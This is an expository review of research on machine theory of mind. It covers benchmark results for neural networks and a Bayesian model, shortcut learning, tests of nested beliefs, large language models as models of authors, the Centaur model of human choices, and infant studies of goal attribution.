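Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their Bayesian model's scores with those of the three networks. Each score is the percentage of video pairs in which the less plausible video was more surprising.

| Test | Cloning, unordered moves | Cloning, sequences | Video prediction | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for an object | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
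| Binding a preference to one agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Preferred object out of reach | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency: old path now pointless | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
| Efficiency: both paths take equal time | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| Efficient versus irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
| Key task: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Key task: barrier not in the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 97.0 |
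| Key task: barrier blocks the object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

The networks learned to find short paths very well. On one efficiency test, all three scored about 99 per cent, slightly more than the Bayesian model. Their low scores on other tests come mostly from learned shortcuts, which differ from network to network.

#### The nearer object

In about 70 per cent of trials on the preference task, the two networks that process sequences predicted that the agent would go to the closer object. Gandhi and colleagues had arranged the scenes so that the preferred object was not consistently nearer or further away. Predictions based only on distance would therefore be right about half the time, as these networks' predictions were.

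Both networks had learned to use preferences during training. On training scenes with two adjacent objects, the video network blurred its prediction across both but leaned towards the preferred one. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that the networks couldn't infer a preference from the longer familiarisation trials in the test because the training trials with two objects lasted only a few steps.

The design of the training set suggests another explanation. In training, whenever an agent had a choice, both objects were next to it, and whenever it had to walk any distance, there was only one object. The network could have learned to predict that an agent chooses its preferred object when both are next to it and otherwise goes to the nearest one. This rule would not have made its predictions in training less accurate, because no training situation involved two distant objects.

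Researchers could test the two explanations by showing the trained networks only the last few steps of each familiarisation trial, so that the trials were as short as in training. The scores should rise if length is the problem, but the networks would still choose the nearer object if the problem is the missing combination.

Even if the second explanation is right, the networks are still partly at fault. The rule "agents go to the object they prefer, wherever it is" covers all the training scenes, while the other rule needs a special condition about distance. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks tend to favour simple solutions, but what was simple for these networks was evidently not what people find simple.

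#### The old location

The network that read unordered moves scored 26 per cent on the preference task, well below chance. A network that ignored the familiarisation trials would score close to chance, so this one must have used them and learned the wrong thing. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that it attributed to the agent a preference for a place instead of an object.

They find this surprising, since objects moved around in the training scenes and the agents followed the object. The training agents taught the network the difference between following an object and going to a place, but it failed to apply this when an agent went to the same place eight times in a row. A missing training example explains this failure less easily than it explains the choice of the nearer object.

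#### Straight to the goal

In the familiarisation trials of the key task, an agent fetches a key, uses it to remove a green barrier, and then walks to an object. It should fetch the key again only if the barrier is still in the way. Gandhi and colleagues found that the networks relied on the simpler rule that agents go directly to the object. This rule gives the right answer when there is no barrier, and the networks scored about 99 per cent. When the barrier blocks the object, both videos in the pair show the agent walking to the key, and the network has to rate the one in which the key is needed as less surprising. A network that always predicts a direct walk would rate both as equally surprising, and the networks scored between 47 and 63 per cent.

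The rule doesn't explain the scores of only 55 to 78 per cent when a barrier is present but not in the way, since it would give the right answer there too. A green barrier seems to have led the networks to predict, at least sometimes, that the agent would go to the key. In training, every agent in a scene with a barrier needed the key, so the presence of a barrier was as good a cue as the agent being blocked by one.

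The amount of data may also have played a part. In training, the agent was confined to a small space with the key beside it, so the walk to the key took up few frames compared with the barrier's disappearance and the walk to the object. Squared error was summed over frames, which gave the walk to the key little weight.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a fourth network by reinforcement learning, giving it an artificial reward for being close to the goal. The extra information didn't help it with preferences, where it scored 45.7 per cent, and it scored 37.9 per cent on the blocking barrier.

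### A failure that may be correct inference

In the test with irrational agents, two agents take the same needless detour in the ninth video. In the eight earlier trials, one took efficient routes while the other walked around walls that weren't there. The detour should be more surprising from the first agent. The video network scored 50.1 per cent, about chance, so past behaviour made no difference to its expectations.

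Gandhi and colleagues regard this as over-generalisation, because the networks expected efficiency even from agents that had already acted inefficiently. But by their description, none of the four training tasks contains an inefficient agent, and they say in an appendix that the training data come from "a reliable expert". An observer whose prior matches that population should expect every agent to be efficient.

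Evidence can overcome a very small prior but not a prior of zero, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an efficient agent takes a needless detour on 2 per cent of trials and a wanderer on 50 per cent. Each detour multiplies the odds in favour of a wanderer by 25, so eight detours multiply them by 25⁸, or about 150 billion. If the observer's prior probability for a wanderer is one in a million, eight detours make it practically certain that the agent is one. If the prior is zero, the posterior is still zero after any number of detours.

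A prior of exactly zero also creates a problem for the Bayesian account. If every agent in training was perfectly efficient, eight detours have zero probability under the prior, and Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. The network's response then depends on its other inductive biases, which may be why the three networks scored so differently after the same training, from 50.1 per cent for video prediction to 73.8 per cent for the network that read unordered moves.

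The Bayesian model's 96.6 per cent also fits this account. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave it a prior that covered everything from highly efficient to random behaviour, so it could conclude that an agent was inefficient as soon as the evidence supported this. The gap between 50.1 and 96.6 per cent may therefore reflect a difference in priors rather than in reasoning ability.

Researchers could test this by changing each model's prior, adding a few hundred wandering agents to the networks' training and restricting the Bayesian model to a single high level of efficiency. If the networks' scores rose and the Bayesian model's fell to about 50, the test would be measuring the information about agents that each model was given.

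Gandhi and colleagues could reply that they explicitly allow networks extra training or built-in knowledge beyond the training episodes, because infants also arrive in the laboratory knowing something about agents. That makes the test a fair challenge to engineers, but it also means that a low score is poor evidence against the claim that meta-training produces Bayesian inference.

### How far the Bayesian model's lead goes

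The Bayesian model scores so much higher than the networks on preferences that minor objections about training would not eliminate the gap. It makes few errors on any of the tests. It did not learn from the 28,000 training episodes as the networks did, because its designers built in its knowledge of agents.

The comparison is still uneven. The networks had to learn from pixels what an agent, a wall and a key are, while the main version of the Bayesian model was given their positions directly. Perceptual difficulty alone can lower scores substantially. When Gandhi and colleagues rendered the same scenes in three dimensions, the video network's score on the pointless-path test fell from 99.2 to 66.3 per cent, although the behaviour was the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a variant of their model that first converts three-dimensional scenes into symbols performed similarly on another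 version of the benchmark, but they give no figures.

The Bayesian model also involved some fitting. It turns each of its three measures of surprise into a plausibility rating and multiplies the ratings, so a video that is implausible in any one respect counts as implausible overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned the weights for these ratings on synthetic data. This is much less fitting than training a network requires, and it is unlikely to explain a lead of 50 points.

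A more useful comparison would give a ToMnet-like network the same symbolic input as the Bayesian model. If the network still chose the nearer object, the failure would be one of generalisation, not vision.

#### AGENT

Another benchmark from the same period, AGENT by Shu and colleagues, lets researchers compare how models perform when the test situations differ more or less from those in training. Like the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, it draws on research with infants and tests whether a model expects agents to pursue objects and to move efficiently. Shu and colleagues checked the answers against adults' judgements. The benchmark leaves out multiple agents, unreachable goals, tool-like actions and irrational agents.

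AGENT has many train-test splits, each of which tests the model on a condition held out from training. According to Gandhi and colleagues, training and test differ relatively little in these splits, while their own benchmark has one split designed to be as demanding as possible. Behaviour cloning did better on AGENT than on their benchmark. They think this is because the method is known to perform poorly when test situations differ systematically from training. The two benchmarks also differ in their scenes and tasks, so the difference in results may not be due to the splits alone, but it fits the view that these networks generalise only to situations similar to those in training.

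According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, networks with few built-in assumptions often fail to generalise as people do in both benchmarks, while models based on inverse planning succeed. However, both inverse-planning models were designed for the kinds of agent in these benchmarks, so neither benchmark tests how well such a model handles agents its designers didn't anticipate. ToMnet's wall followers would be a good test case.

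### What infants do on the same tests

The benchmark's expected answers came from earlier studies of infants, most of which used different displays, such as hands reaching for toys. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the benchmark's own videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. Each video froze when the agent reached an object, and an experimenter who didn't know which video was playing recorded how long the infant kept looking. The first experiment had 26 infants and covered two of the tasks. The second had 58 and covered six, with 47 to 49 infants on each.

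| What the agent does | Did infants look longer? |
|---|---|
| Goes to the other object after the two trade places | Yes, in both experiments (p = 0.040 and 0.049) |
| Takes a needless detour after being efficient | Yes, in both experiments (p = 0.016 and 0.008) |
| Goes to the other object, compared with a new agent that does so | No reliable difference (p = 0.071) |
| Goes to the other object when its favourite is within reach, compared with when it isn't | No difference (p = 0.891) |

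The infants passed the tests of object preferences that the networks failed. Each experiment alone gives modest evidence, since both p-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but the second was preregistered and replicated the first. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the neural networks they tested failed to capture what infants know.

The results were different on the next two tests. The infants didn't reliably connect a preference with a particular agent, and if anything they looked longer at the ending that the benchmark counts as expected. The networks scored 48 to 50 per cent, which fails by the benchmark's standard but doesn't separate them from 11-month-olds. Only the Bayesian model, which scored 99.2 per cent, performed differently from the infants. When the favourite object was out of reach, the networks even did better than the infants, judging by the infants' looking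 times.

Infants may have the expectation even though their looking times didn't differ. The shapes have no eyes or faces, the view from above is unusual, and infants in other studies did link preferences to particular people when they watched live actors. Still, the results make "infant-like" an ambiguous standard, because a model can match either what psychologists believe infants know or how infants responded to these videos.

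The test with irrational agents has the same problem. Stojnić and colleagues note that earlier studies support two predictions about an agent that has always been inefficient. Infants might have no expectations about it, or they might still be surprised when it continues to be inefficient. The researchers describe infants' expectation of efficiency as a default. If infants apply that default even to an agent that has moved inefficiently for eight trials, a network that predicts efficient action from every agent is more like them than the benchmark's scoring suggests.

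Infants' results can't be put on the same scale as the networks' scores. As Gandhi and colleagues point out, researchers compare average looking times across a group of infants, so no looking time would count as 100 per cent. The amounts of experience are also hard to compare. The networks had 28,000 episodes. The infants needed only eight short videos to form an expectation about an unfamiliar kind of display, but they had also been watching people for 11 months.

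### Later networks

The low scores on preferences could have been a weakness specific to recurrent networks. Hein and Diepold (2022), in *Comparing Intuitions About Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, tried a video transformer, which can relate any part of a video to any other part instead of carrying a running memory forward. It matched the intuitions attributed to infants more closely than the earlier networks had. But Hein and Diepold examined its errors and found that it tended to exploit particularities of the training data. Their workshop report, *BIB Challenge*, adds that it did not generalise as desired on some of the tasks.

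The improvement shows that architecture matters, so the first three networks' scores are not a limit on what networks can learn from these episodes. The errors suggest that a network can score better without learning the intended rule. This can easily happen in this benchmark, because a network that goes straight to the object gets about 99 per cent on one version of the key task and about 50 per cent on another. Averaging the versions would hide the rule that produced both scores.

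#### An attempt to design shortcuts out

Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin tried to make shortcuts less useful when they rebuilt ToMnet as ToMnet-N (in the workshop volume edited by Alon and colleagues). They generated more varied maps with Wave Function Collapse, an algorithm that fills in a map piece by piece so that neighbouring pieces fit together. They also had the network predict one action at a time instead of several outcomes at once, and dropped the mental state net because they thought it encouraged shortcuts. They still attribute the network's success to pattern recognition, and suggest that a true machine theory of mind may need something other than current meta-learning.

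That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, which includes no test that pattern recognition would fail. More varied maps are also not enough by themselves, because they separate two rules only if the rules make different predictions on some of the maps. As Aru and colleagues pointed out, an observer can solve ToMnet's false-belief task using distances alone, and it could do so in thousands of different mazes if distance and visibility always changed together. Dropping the mental state net may have made this problem worse, because a network that can't follow the current episode can't record what the agent has seen.

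Gandhi and colleagues' method is better suited to the question. Each pair of endings compares the intended rule with a particular alternative, so a low score often shows which alternative the network used. Researchers can learn this without deciding whether the network "really" understands agents.

### From beliefs to beliefs about beliefs

*Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (Wang and Wang, 2025) reports a more optimistic result. Wang and Wang trained transformers from scratch on written versions of the Sally-Anne test. In each story, several characters enter and leave a room, and a character may move an object to another container on the way out. Anyone still in the room sees the move. The training questions were all first-order, such as where Oliver thinks the ball is. Wang and Wang then asked second-order questions, such as where Oliver thinks Jack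 thinks the ball is, and third-order questions, which add another layer of belief.

Wang and Wang used twelve settings, with four to six characters and three or four containers, and about a million training examples in each. The networks had 370 million parameters and answered nearly all the first-order questions correctly. With three containers, where random guessing would get 33 per cent right, they got 56 to 79 per cent of the second-order questions right and 46 to 69 per cent of the third-order ones. Wang and Wang conclude that networks can generalise spontaneously from first-order to higher-order theory of mind, without any other advanced skills.

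The chance baseline of 33 per cent is too low, because a network trained on first-order questions has already learned to predict where each character believes the object is. It would do far better than chance on second-order questions by answering with one character's own belief. The correct answer to "Where does Oliver think Jack thinks the ball is?" depends on who left first. If Oliver was in the room when Jack left, he knows what Jack believes, so the answer is Jack's belief. Otherwise Oliver assumes that the ball is where he last saw it, so the answer is Oliver's own belief.

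Consider a network that ignores the second name and always gives the first character's own belief. With *n* characters there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and in *m* of them the first character saw the second one leave. The network is right in all the other pairs. In these *m* pairs it is right only if the two characters happen to believe the same thing, which has a probability of 1/q with *q* containers. If all pairs and containers are equally likely, its accuracy is

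1 − [m / (n(n − 1))] × (1 − 1/q)

With four characters, four such pairs and three containers, this is 1 − (4/12) × (2/3), or 77.8 per cent. The results for the other settings with three containers follow.

| Characters | Pairs in which the first saw the second leave | Trained network (%) | First character's own belief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 78.7 | 77.8 |
| 5 | 7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| 5 | 8 | 62.3 | 73.3 |
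| 6 | 7 | 65.9 | 84.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 61.9 | 82.2 |
| 6 | 9 | 55.8 | 80.0 |

The trained network is more accurate than this rule in one setting, by less than a point, and less accurate in the other five. So it wasn't simply following the rule, but its accuracy doesn't show that it used nested reasoning.

Picking one of the names in the question at random and giving that character's belief would come even closer to the average results. With one name, this method is always right. With three containers, it is right 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 of the time, or 66.7 per cent, for two names, and 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 of the time, or 55.6 per cent, for three. The trained networks averaged 65.8 per cent on second-order questions and 58.4 per cent on third-order ones.

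Accuracy fell sharply from the first order to the second and only a little from the second to the third, which Wang and Wang consider a sign of human-like development. Guessing between names produces the same pattern. It would also help explain why adding a fourth container changed the scores so little, since the network would be choosing between characters, not containers. But it can't explain why accuracy varied so much between settings, because such guesses would score the same in all of them.

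The larger networks provide better evidence. When Wang and Wang increased the size to 1.1 billion parameters, accuracy on both higher orders rose above 80 per cent. That is well above guessing between names and, in most settings, also above the rule of always answering second-order questions with the first character's belief. Aru and Vicente (2018), in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, had compared the objectives and learning signals of brains and machines and concluded that simply scaling up the algorithms of the time would most likely not lead to human-level theory of mind. In this case, size alone improved generalisation to questions that a network had never seen in training, though a gain on one artificial task doesn't refute their conclusion.

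Researchers could settle whether the networks reason about nested beliefs by using the existing data. They would leave out the questions in which both characters believe the same thing and divide the rest by whether the first character saw the second one leave. A network that always gives the first character's belief would score 0 per cent when the first character saw the second leave and 100 per cent when the first character did not. A network that guesses between the two names would score about 50 per cent on both groups. Only a network that keeps track of who saw what would do well on both.

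## Whether large language models learn a prior over people

Wang and Wang trained their networks on one narrow kind of story. Large language models learn from text that many people wrote for their own reasons, so they might learn something about people in general. Andreas (2022) gives the standard argument that they do in *Language Models as Agent Models*. A language model learns to predict the next word, and what people write depends on their beliefs and goals, so the model can predict better if it infers what kind of author is writing. For example, a plausible continuation of "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that" depends on what else a person with this unusual belief would think.

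Language models train on the same log loss as ToMnet's action predictions, so the ideal predictor is again Bayesian, but its prior is over types of author rather than types of agent.

### An encyclopedia with three types of author

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both, including any contradictions. The three types are equally common. Each of the 10,000 articles consists of ten statements by a single author. The recurrent network received no information about who wrote each article.

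The ideal predictions are easy to calculate if the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An O author takes only half of their statements from set A, so after one A statement the author is twice as likely to be type A as type O. The next statement then comes from set A with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.83. After five A statements, the odds are 32 to 1 that the author is type A, but a single B statement would prove the author is type O.

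When Andreas had the trained network write articles, 31 per cent were consistent with a type A author, 33 per cent with type B, and 36 per cent only with type O. The network had learned to keep each article consistent with one author's beliefs. A linear classifier could also identify the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. If each token is one statement, this is as good as possible, because one O author in 16 happens to begin with five statements from the same set and can't be told apart from an A or B author. That limits accuracy to 1 − 1/3 × 1/16, or 97.9 per cent.

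This cleanly demonstrates that a network can discover author types from unlabelled text, but real authors don't fall into three types with fixed lists of beliefs.

### How far the analogy with ToMnet goes

ToMnet and large language models both learn from a small amount of data on each of many agents, without type labels. But ToMnet's training data are grouped by agent, while web text rarely is. Two posts by the same person may appear in separate documents with nothing to connect them, so the model gains nothing by recognising that they share an author.

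A document can also have several authors, as in a forum thread or an interview. The model then has to infer when the author changes, much like the networks that Genewein and colleagues trained on sequences with unmarked changes. Andreas adds that some of the text comes from automatic processes that have no beliefs or goals. He suggests that even a few documents with notes on their authors' beliefs and goals might help.

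Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it answers as a helpful assistant. After this, its output no longer predicts what the original population of authors would write next. The model may still infer a good deal about the person it is talking to, but its answers don't directly reveal its prior over people.

### Signs of author inference in real text

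Andreas's evidence from real text is now mostly of historical interest. One example is a recurrent network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One of its 4,096 units predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92 per cent accuracy. Setting that unit by hand made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews, which shows that the network used what it had inferred. However, a reviewer's opinion of one product is closer to what ToMnet's mental state embedding is meant to capture than to a lasting trait.

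Another experiment asked a model questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. The model answered about 38 per cent of them truthfully after an ordinary prompt, 58 per cent after a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and under 20 per cent after a series of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no facts relevant to the questions, so the model seems to have inferred what sort of person was answering. But the professor's prompt also described a wish to be truthful, which the model may have followed as an instruction.

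Later work looked for lasting traits. Chen and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read a user's characteristics from a language model's internal activity, as Hieu Minh Nguyen describes in a survey for the 2025 workshop volume edited by Alon and colleagues. The classifiers were nearly perfect on the original data and averaged 80 per cent accuracy on real conversations. Their accuracy also rose as a conversation went on, as expected if the model accumulates evidence about one person. But knowing categories such as a person's age or education does little to predict how that person will act.

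### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on people's choices in psychology experiments. They called the resulting model Centaur. Its training dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and each participant's session is written out as text. A typical transcript describes two slot machines, then lists which one the participant chose each time and how many points it gave.

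Centaur's training counted only errors in predicting the participants' choices, not the rest of the text. This is meta-training in much the same sense as ToMnet's, with participants in place of maze agents, and the data are grouped by agent, unlike web text. There were also far more participants than ToMnet's 120 neural agents, and training went through the data only once, so Centaur had little opportunity to memorise individual participants.

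Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. They also tested Centaur on a familiar task with a new cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships), a task with three options where the closest training experiments had two, and a test of logical reasoning, which Psych-101 leaves out. The table gives the average log loss per choice (lower is better).

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
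|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of about 0.64 to the choices people made, compared with 0.57 for the specialised models. It beat those models in all but one of the experiments. Llama came close to the specialised models before being trained on Psych-101, so it had already learned something useful about how people choose from ordinary text.

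Centaur may lead partly because the models it was compared with were weak. In an experiment on choosing between products, Binz and colleagues used Centaur's predictions to find what simpler models missed. This led them to a weighted average of two rules of thumb, which fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

#### Simulated participants

The most direct evidence of a prior over people comes from having Centaur generate all the choices itself. As Aswadi and colleagues argued, a sequence that a network generates without starting observations is a draw from its implicit prior.

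Binz and colleagues did this with the two-step task, in which a player picks a spaceship that usually flies to one planet and occasionally to another, and looks for treasure there. Suppose a ship goes to its unusual planet and the player finds treasure. A "model-free" player picks the same ship again because it led to treasure. A "model-based" player switches to the other ship, which usually goes to that planet. Some of Centaur's simulated players were model-free, some were model-based, and some mixed the two, as in the human data. A network that had learned just the average player would have produced only mixtures.

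The simulated people aren't always believable. A news article in Science (2025) reports critics' complaints that Centaur can recall too many digits and has superhuman reaction times, which would mean that its prior includes people unlike any real ones.

General language models also have trouble reproducing the spread of human behaviour. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) used a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who expects a request of 20 should request 19, someone who expects 19 should request 18, and so on, so the requests show how many steps ahead people think. Nearly all the advanced methods tested failed to reproduce the human distribution of requests.

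### The average participant and the individual

A model can accurately predict how often a population makes each choice without learning anything about an individual. Suppose half the participants choose the safer of two lotteries nine times in ten, and the other half do so one time in ten. A model that uses only the population average gives each lottery a probability of 0.5, and its average log loss is 0.69. If it instead applies Bayes' rule after observing one choice, it gives the same choice a probability of 0.82 the next time, and its average loss falls to 0.47. If it is told which group the participant belongs to, its average loss is 0.33.

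Centaur's scores don't separate these abilities. It is given a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, so its loss of 0.44 reflects both what it has learned about people in general and anything it has learned about this person. In many of the experiments, the earlier choices also reveal which option gives the highest reward, which would help predict what any participant would choose next.

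Researchers could separate the two using experiments without feedback, such as choices between described lotteries. They would compare Centaur's loss when it is given the participant's own earlier choices with its loss when it is given another participant's choices on the same lotteries. The wrong history could cause confident mistakes, as with ToMnet's shuffled embeddings, so a version of Centaur trained without any history would be a fairer baseline.

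Another Centaur result suggests that its adaptation has limits. In a game about predicting other players, it predicted human players' choices with 64 per cent accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35 per cent. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives 64 per cent as Centaur's maximum accuracy across the experiments, but the figure is from this game.) Binz and colleagues count the lower accuracy as a success because human participants had the same difficulty. The result also suggests that Centaur's expectations about people were too strong for the artificial player's moves to overcome.

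Even if Centaur adapted well to a cautious gambler within one experiment, it might not be able to use what it had learned to predict the same person's behaviour elsewhere. According to *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the psychologist Geoff Bird considers this ability to generalise across contexts for one individual the core of theory of mind. The same workshop volume includes SUITE, a project by Mo and colleagues to test individualised theory of mind in language models on a larger scale. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 neglects individual differences. They want to add participants' ages, personality traits and social backgrounds, and they warn that the data are strongly biased towards educated people in rich Western countries. A prior learned from these participants may fit other people badly.

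### Objections to Centaur

The main published objection is that Centaur may not understand the tasks. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) systematically altered Centaur's prompts to test whether it relies on the meaning of a task or on superficial statistical cues. They conclude that its fundamental limitation is in understanding instructions.

Such cues could help because someone who has pressed C five times in a row will probably press it again, whatever C stands for. Binz and colleagues' altered tasks don't rule this out. Replacing spaceships with magic carpets changes the words but not the structure of the task, so patterns in the sequence of key presses should carry over. People also repeat their choices when there are three options.

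The objection matters less for whether Centaur learned a prior over people than for whether it is a theory of the mind. A model that adjusted its predictions to how often a particular participant repeats a choice would have learned something about that person, even without understanding the game. If it predicted the same repetition rate for everyone, it would have learned only the average.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects instead that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism and the same method could model data that have nothing to do with people. This is a strong argument against treating Centaur as an explanation of how people think, but not against a learned prior, because such a prior is supposed to depend on the population in the training data.

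### What language models represent about characters' beliefs

Andreas's claim also covers the people a text describes, who may believe things the author knows are false. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of such beliefs inside Mistral-7B, a small language model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The model then reads a statement about what is in the jug.

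Zhu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activity of each attention head, a component that passes information between words. The classifiers for many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most classifiers could not predict whether Noor believed it, but those for a group of heads in the middle layers did so with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

To reach that number, the model must have combined, to some extent, whether Noor saw the swap with what the statement says. She believes the statement if she saw the swap and it says almond, or if she missed the swap and it says oat. A linear classifier given only those two facts separately could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75 per cent. The model could still have combined them with a crude rule, such as "people who miss a change believe the opposite of the truth".

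Zhu and colleagues then pushed the heads' activity in the direction that their classifiers associated with a false statement that the character believes. The table shows the percentage of questions Mistral answered correctly before and after.

| What the model had to infer | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, from what the character saw | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 |
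| Action, from what the character saw | 92 → 88 | 30 → 41 |
| Belief, from what the character did | 91 → 61 | 22 → 44 |

Pushing in a random direction changed little, so the representation does affect the answers. In the first task, the model also got both versions of a story right 58 per cent of the time, up from 31. In the last task, its accuracy fell more on true beliefs than it rose on false ones, which looks more like a general shift towards answering that the character is mistaken than better reasoning.

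Nguyen's survey describes a follow-up by Bortoletto and colleagues, in which such classifiers were more accurate with larger and fine-tuned models. Even a very small model represented what was true in the story. Tracking the facts therefore seems easier than tracking what each character believes.

### Whether GPT-4o has one model of how minds work

Many researchers have used psychologists' theory-of-mind tests on language models, with conflicting results. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) says that either the tests are valid and some language models have a theory of mind, or the models lack one and the tests need rethinking. Soubki and Rambow (2025) found a reason to doubt the tests. Of 16 studies they surveyed, fewer than half had checked for patterns that only a machine might exploit.

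Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, ask whether a language model's answers could all come from a single causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, even an unusual one. They avoid comparing the answers with people's. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in November 2024, so the results are about an older model.

In their first scenario, a character stands beside a box, with a basket 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, and the character has beliefs about the contents and likes or dislikes each fruit. A sensible character walks to the basket only if they believe that the box holds only a fruit they dislike and that the basket holds something better. Across all 243 combinations, GPT-4o's predictions agreed better with a full model of this reasoning than with versions that left out beliefs, desires or the effort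 of walking.

The second scenario has the same logic but different details. The character is at a film festival and can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. If GPT-4o used a single abstract model for both scenarios, its answers should match. Its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation was only 0.48 for its predictions of actions and 0.18 for its inferences about desires.

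#### Working forwards and backwards

Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's inferences from actions to mental states were consistent with its predictions from mental states to actions. They applied Bayes' rule to the predictions and compared the result with what GPT-4o inferred when asked directly. An earlier version of the paper, in Alon and colleagues' 2025 volume, gives correlations for the film scenario of 0.03 for beliefs, 0.57 for desires and 0.13 for both together.

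This is good evidence of inconsistency, but Bayes' rule also needs a prior over mental states, and GPT-4o's may differ from the researchers'. It may assume, for example, that most people like most films. A different prior would lower its score even if it were perfectly consistent, although the prior would have to be very uneven to explain a correlation of 0.03.

A more lenient test checked only whether GPT-4o would predict the original action when given back the inferred mental state. In the film scenario, it did so 81 per cent of the time for beliefs, 84 per cent for desires and 89 per cent for both. The earlier version of the paper calls this agreement striking, but the 2026 version counts it as a failure because it is below the maximum.

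But the maximum isn't always 100 per cent. Someone who likes both genres has no reason to wait for the later film, so no belief can explain why they did. If every combination counts equally, a perfectly consistent reasoner that followed the researchers' rule for sensible behaviour would score 83 per cent for beliefs and 72 per cent for desires. GPT-4o could exceed the second figure because its predictions didn't always follow that rule. Only GPT-4o's 89 per cent for both together is clearly below what such a reasoner would score.

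Muchovej and colleagues expect other language models to do no better, because these models struggle to recover causal structure from statistical regularities, though they allow that larger ones might. Their results are evidence against a single general model of minds, but Andreas claimed less than that. Training rewards a language model for predicting what people write about fruit and about film festivals, but the log loss doesn't require the two sets of predictions to be consistent. A model could be good at guessing what kind of person wrote each text and still give characters in different texts different psychologies.

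## Whether learned inductive biases explain how children understand minds

Children start to form expectations about other people before they can speak. Bayesian models describe these expectations as a prior over minds. An infant who sees a woman reach for a toy considers "she wants that toy" more likely than "she likes moving her arm to the left". These models specify what the infant assumes, but usually not where the assumption came from. Meta-learning is a possible source, because it turns experience of many agents into a bias towards some explanations of what the next one does.

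### Three views of where the expectations come from

Nativists hold that evolution gave children their expectations about agents. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke uses the term core knowledge for a small set of abstract assumptions that infants don't have to learn, including that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently.

Gopnik and Wellman (1992), in *Why the Child's Theory of Mind Really Is a Theory*, argue that children revise their understanding of minds much as scientists revise theories. Young children explain actions by what people want and what they can see. Counterexamples then build up, such as people looking for things in the wrong place. Children first ignore these, then patch the old theory, and finally adopt a new one in which people act on beliefs that may be false. This would explain why most three-year-olds fail the Sally-Anne test and most five-year-olds pass it.

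In the meta-learning view, children's expectations about others are a bias learned across many agents. The inner loop is the child's quick inference about one person, and the outer loop could be either early experience or evolution. If the outer loop is evolution, infants are born with the bias. The view is then equivalent to core knowledge with an account of its origin, so the two make the same predictions about newborns.

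The views can also be combined. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) contrasts two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." The paper proposes that one-year-olds use only the first kind of explanation, which mentions a goal but no mental state, and that children later construct the second kind as a useful theoretical extension of the first.

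### What infants expect of other people's actions

Most of the evidence comes from habituation studies, in which researchers repeat an event until an infant loses interest and then change something.

In a classic study by Woodward (1998), infants of six and nine months watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys. The toys then swapped places. Infants of both ages looked longer when the person reached to the old place for the other toy than when she reached to a new place for the same toy. They had apparently encoded the action by its goal rather than its path. They didn't respond this way when an inanimate object moved to the toys.

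A nativist can explain this result, but so can someone who thinks infants learned it, because six-month-olds have already seen many reaches. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, look equally long at both endings. Six-month-olds who are good at reaching are also better than their peers at predicting where someone else's reach will end. However, *The sticky mittens paradigm* notes that most of this evidence is descriptive or correlational, so infants who are more mature overall may simply be better at both. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) reports that infants can work out the goals of reaches they can't yet perform. The younger infants' failure may therefore be due more to an ambiguous scene than to a missing concept.

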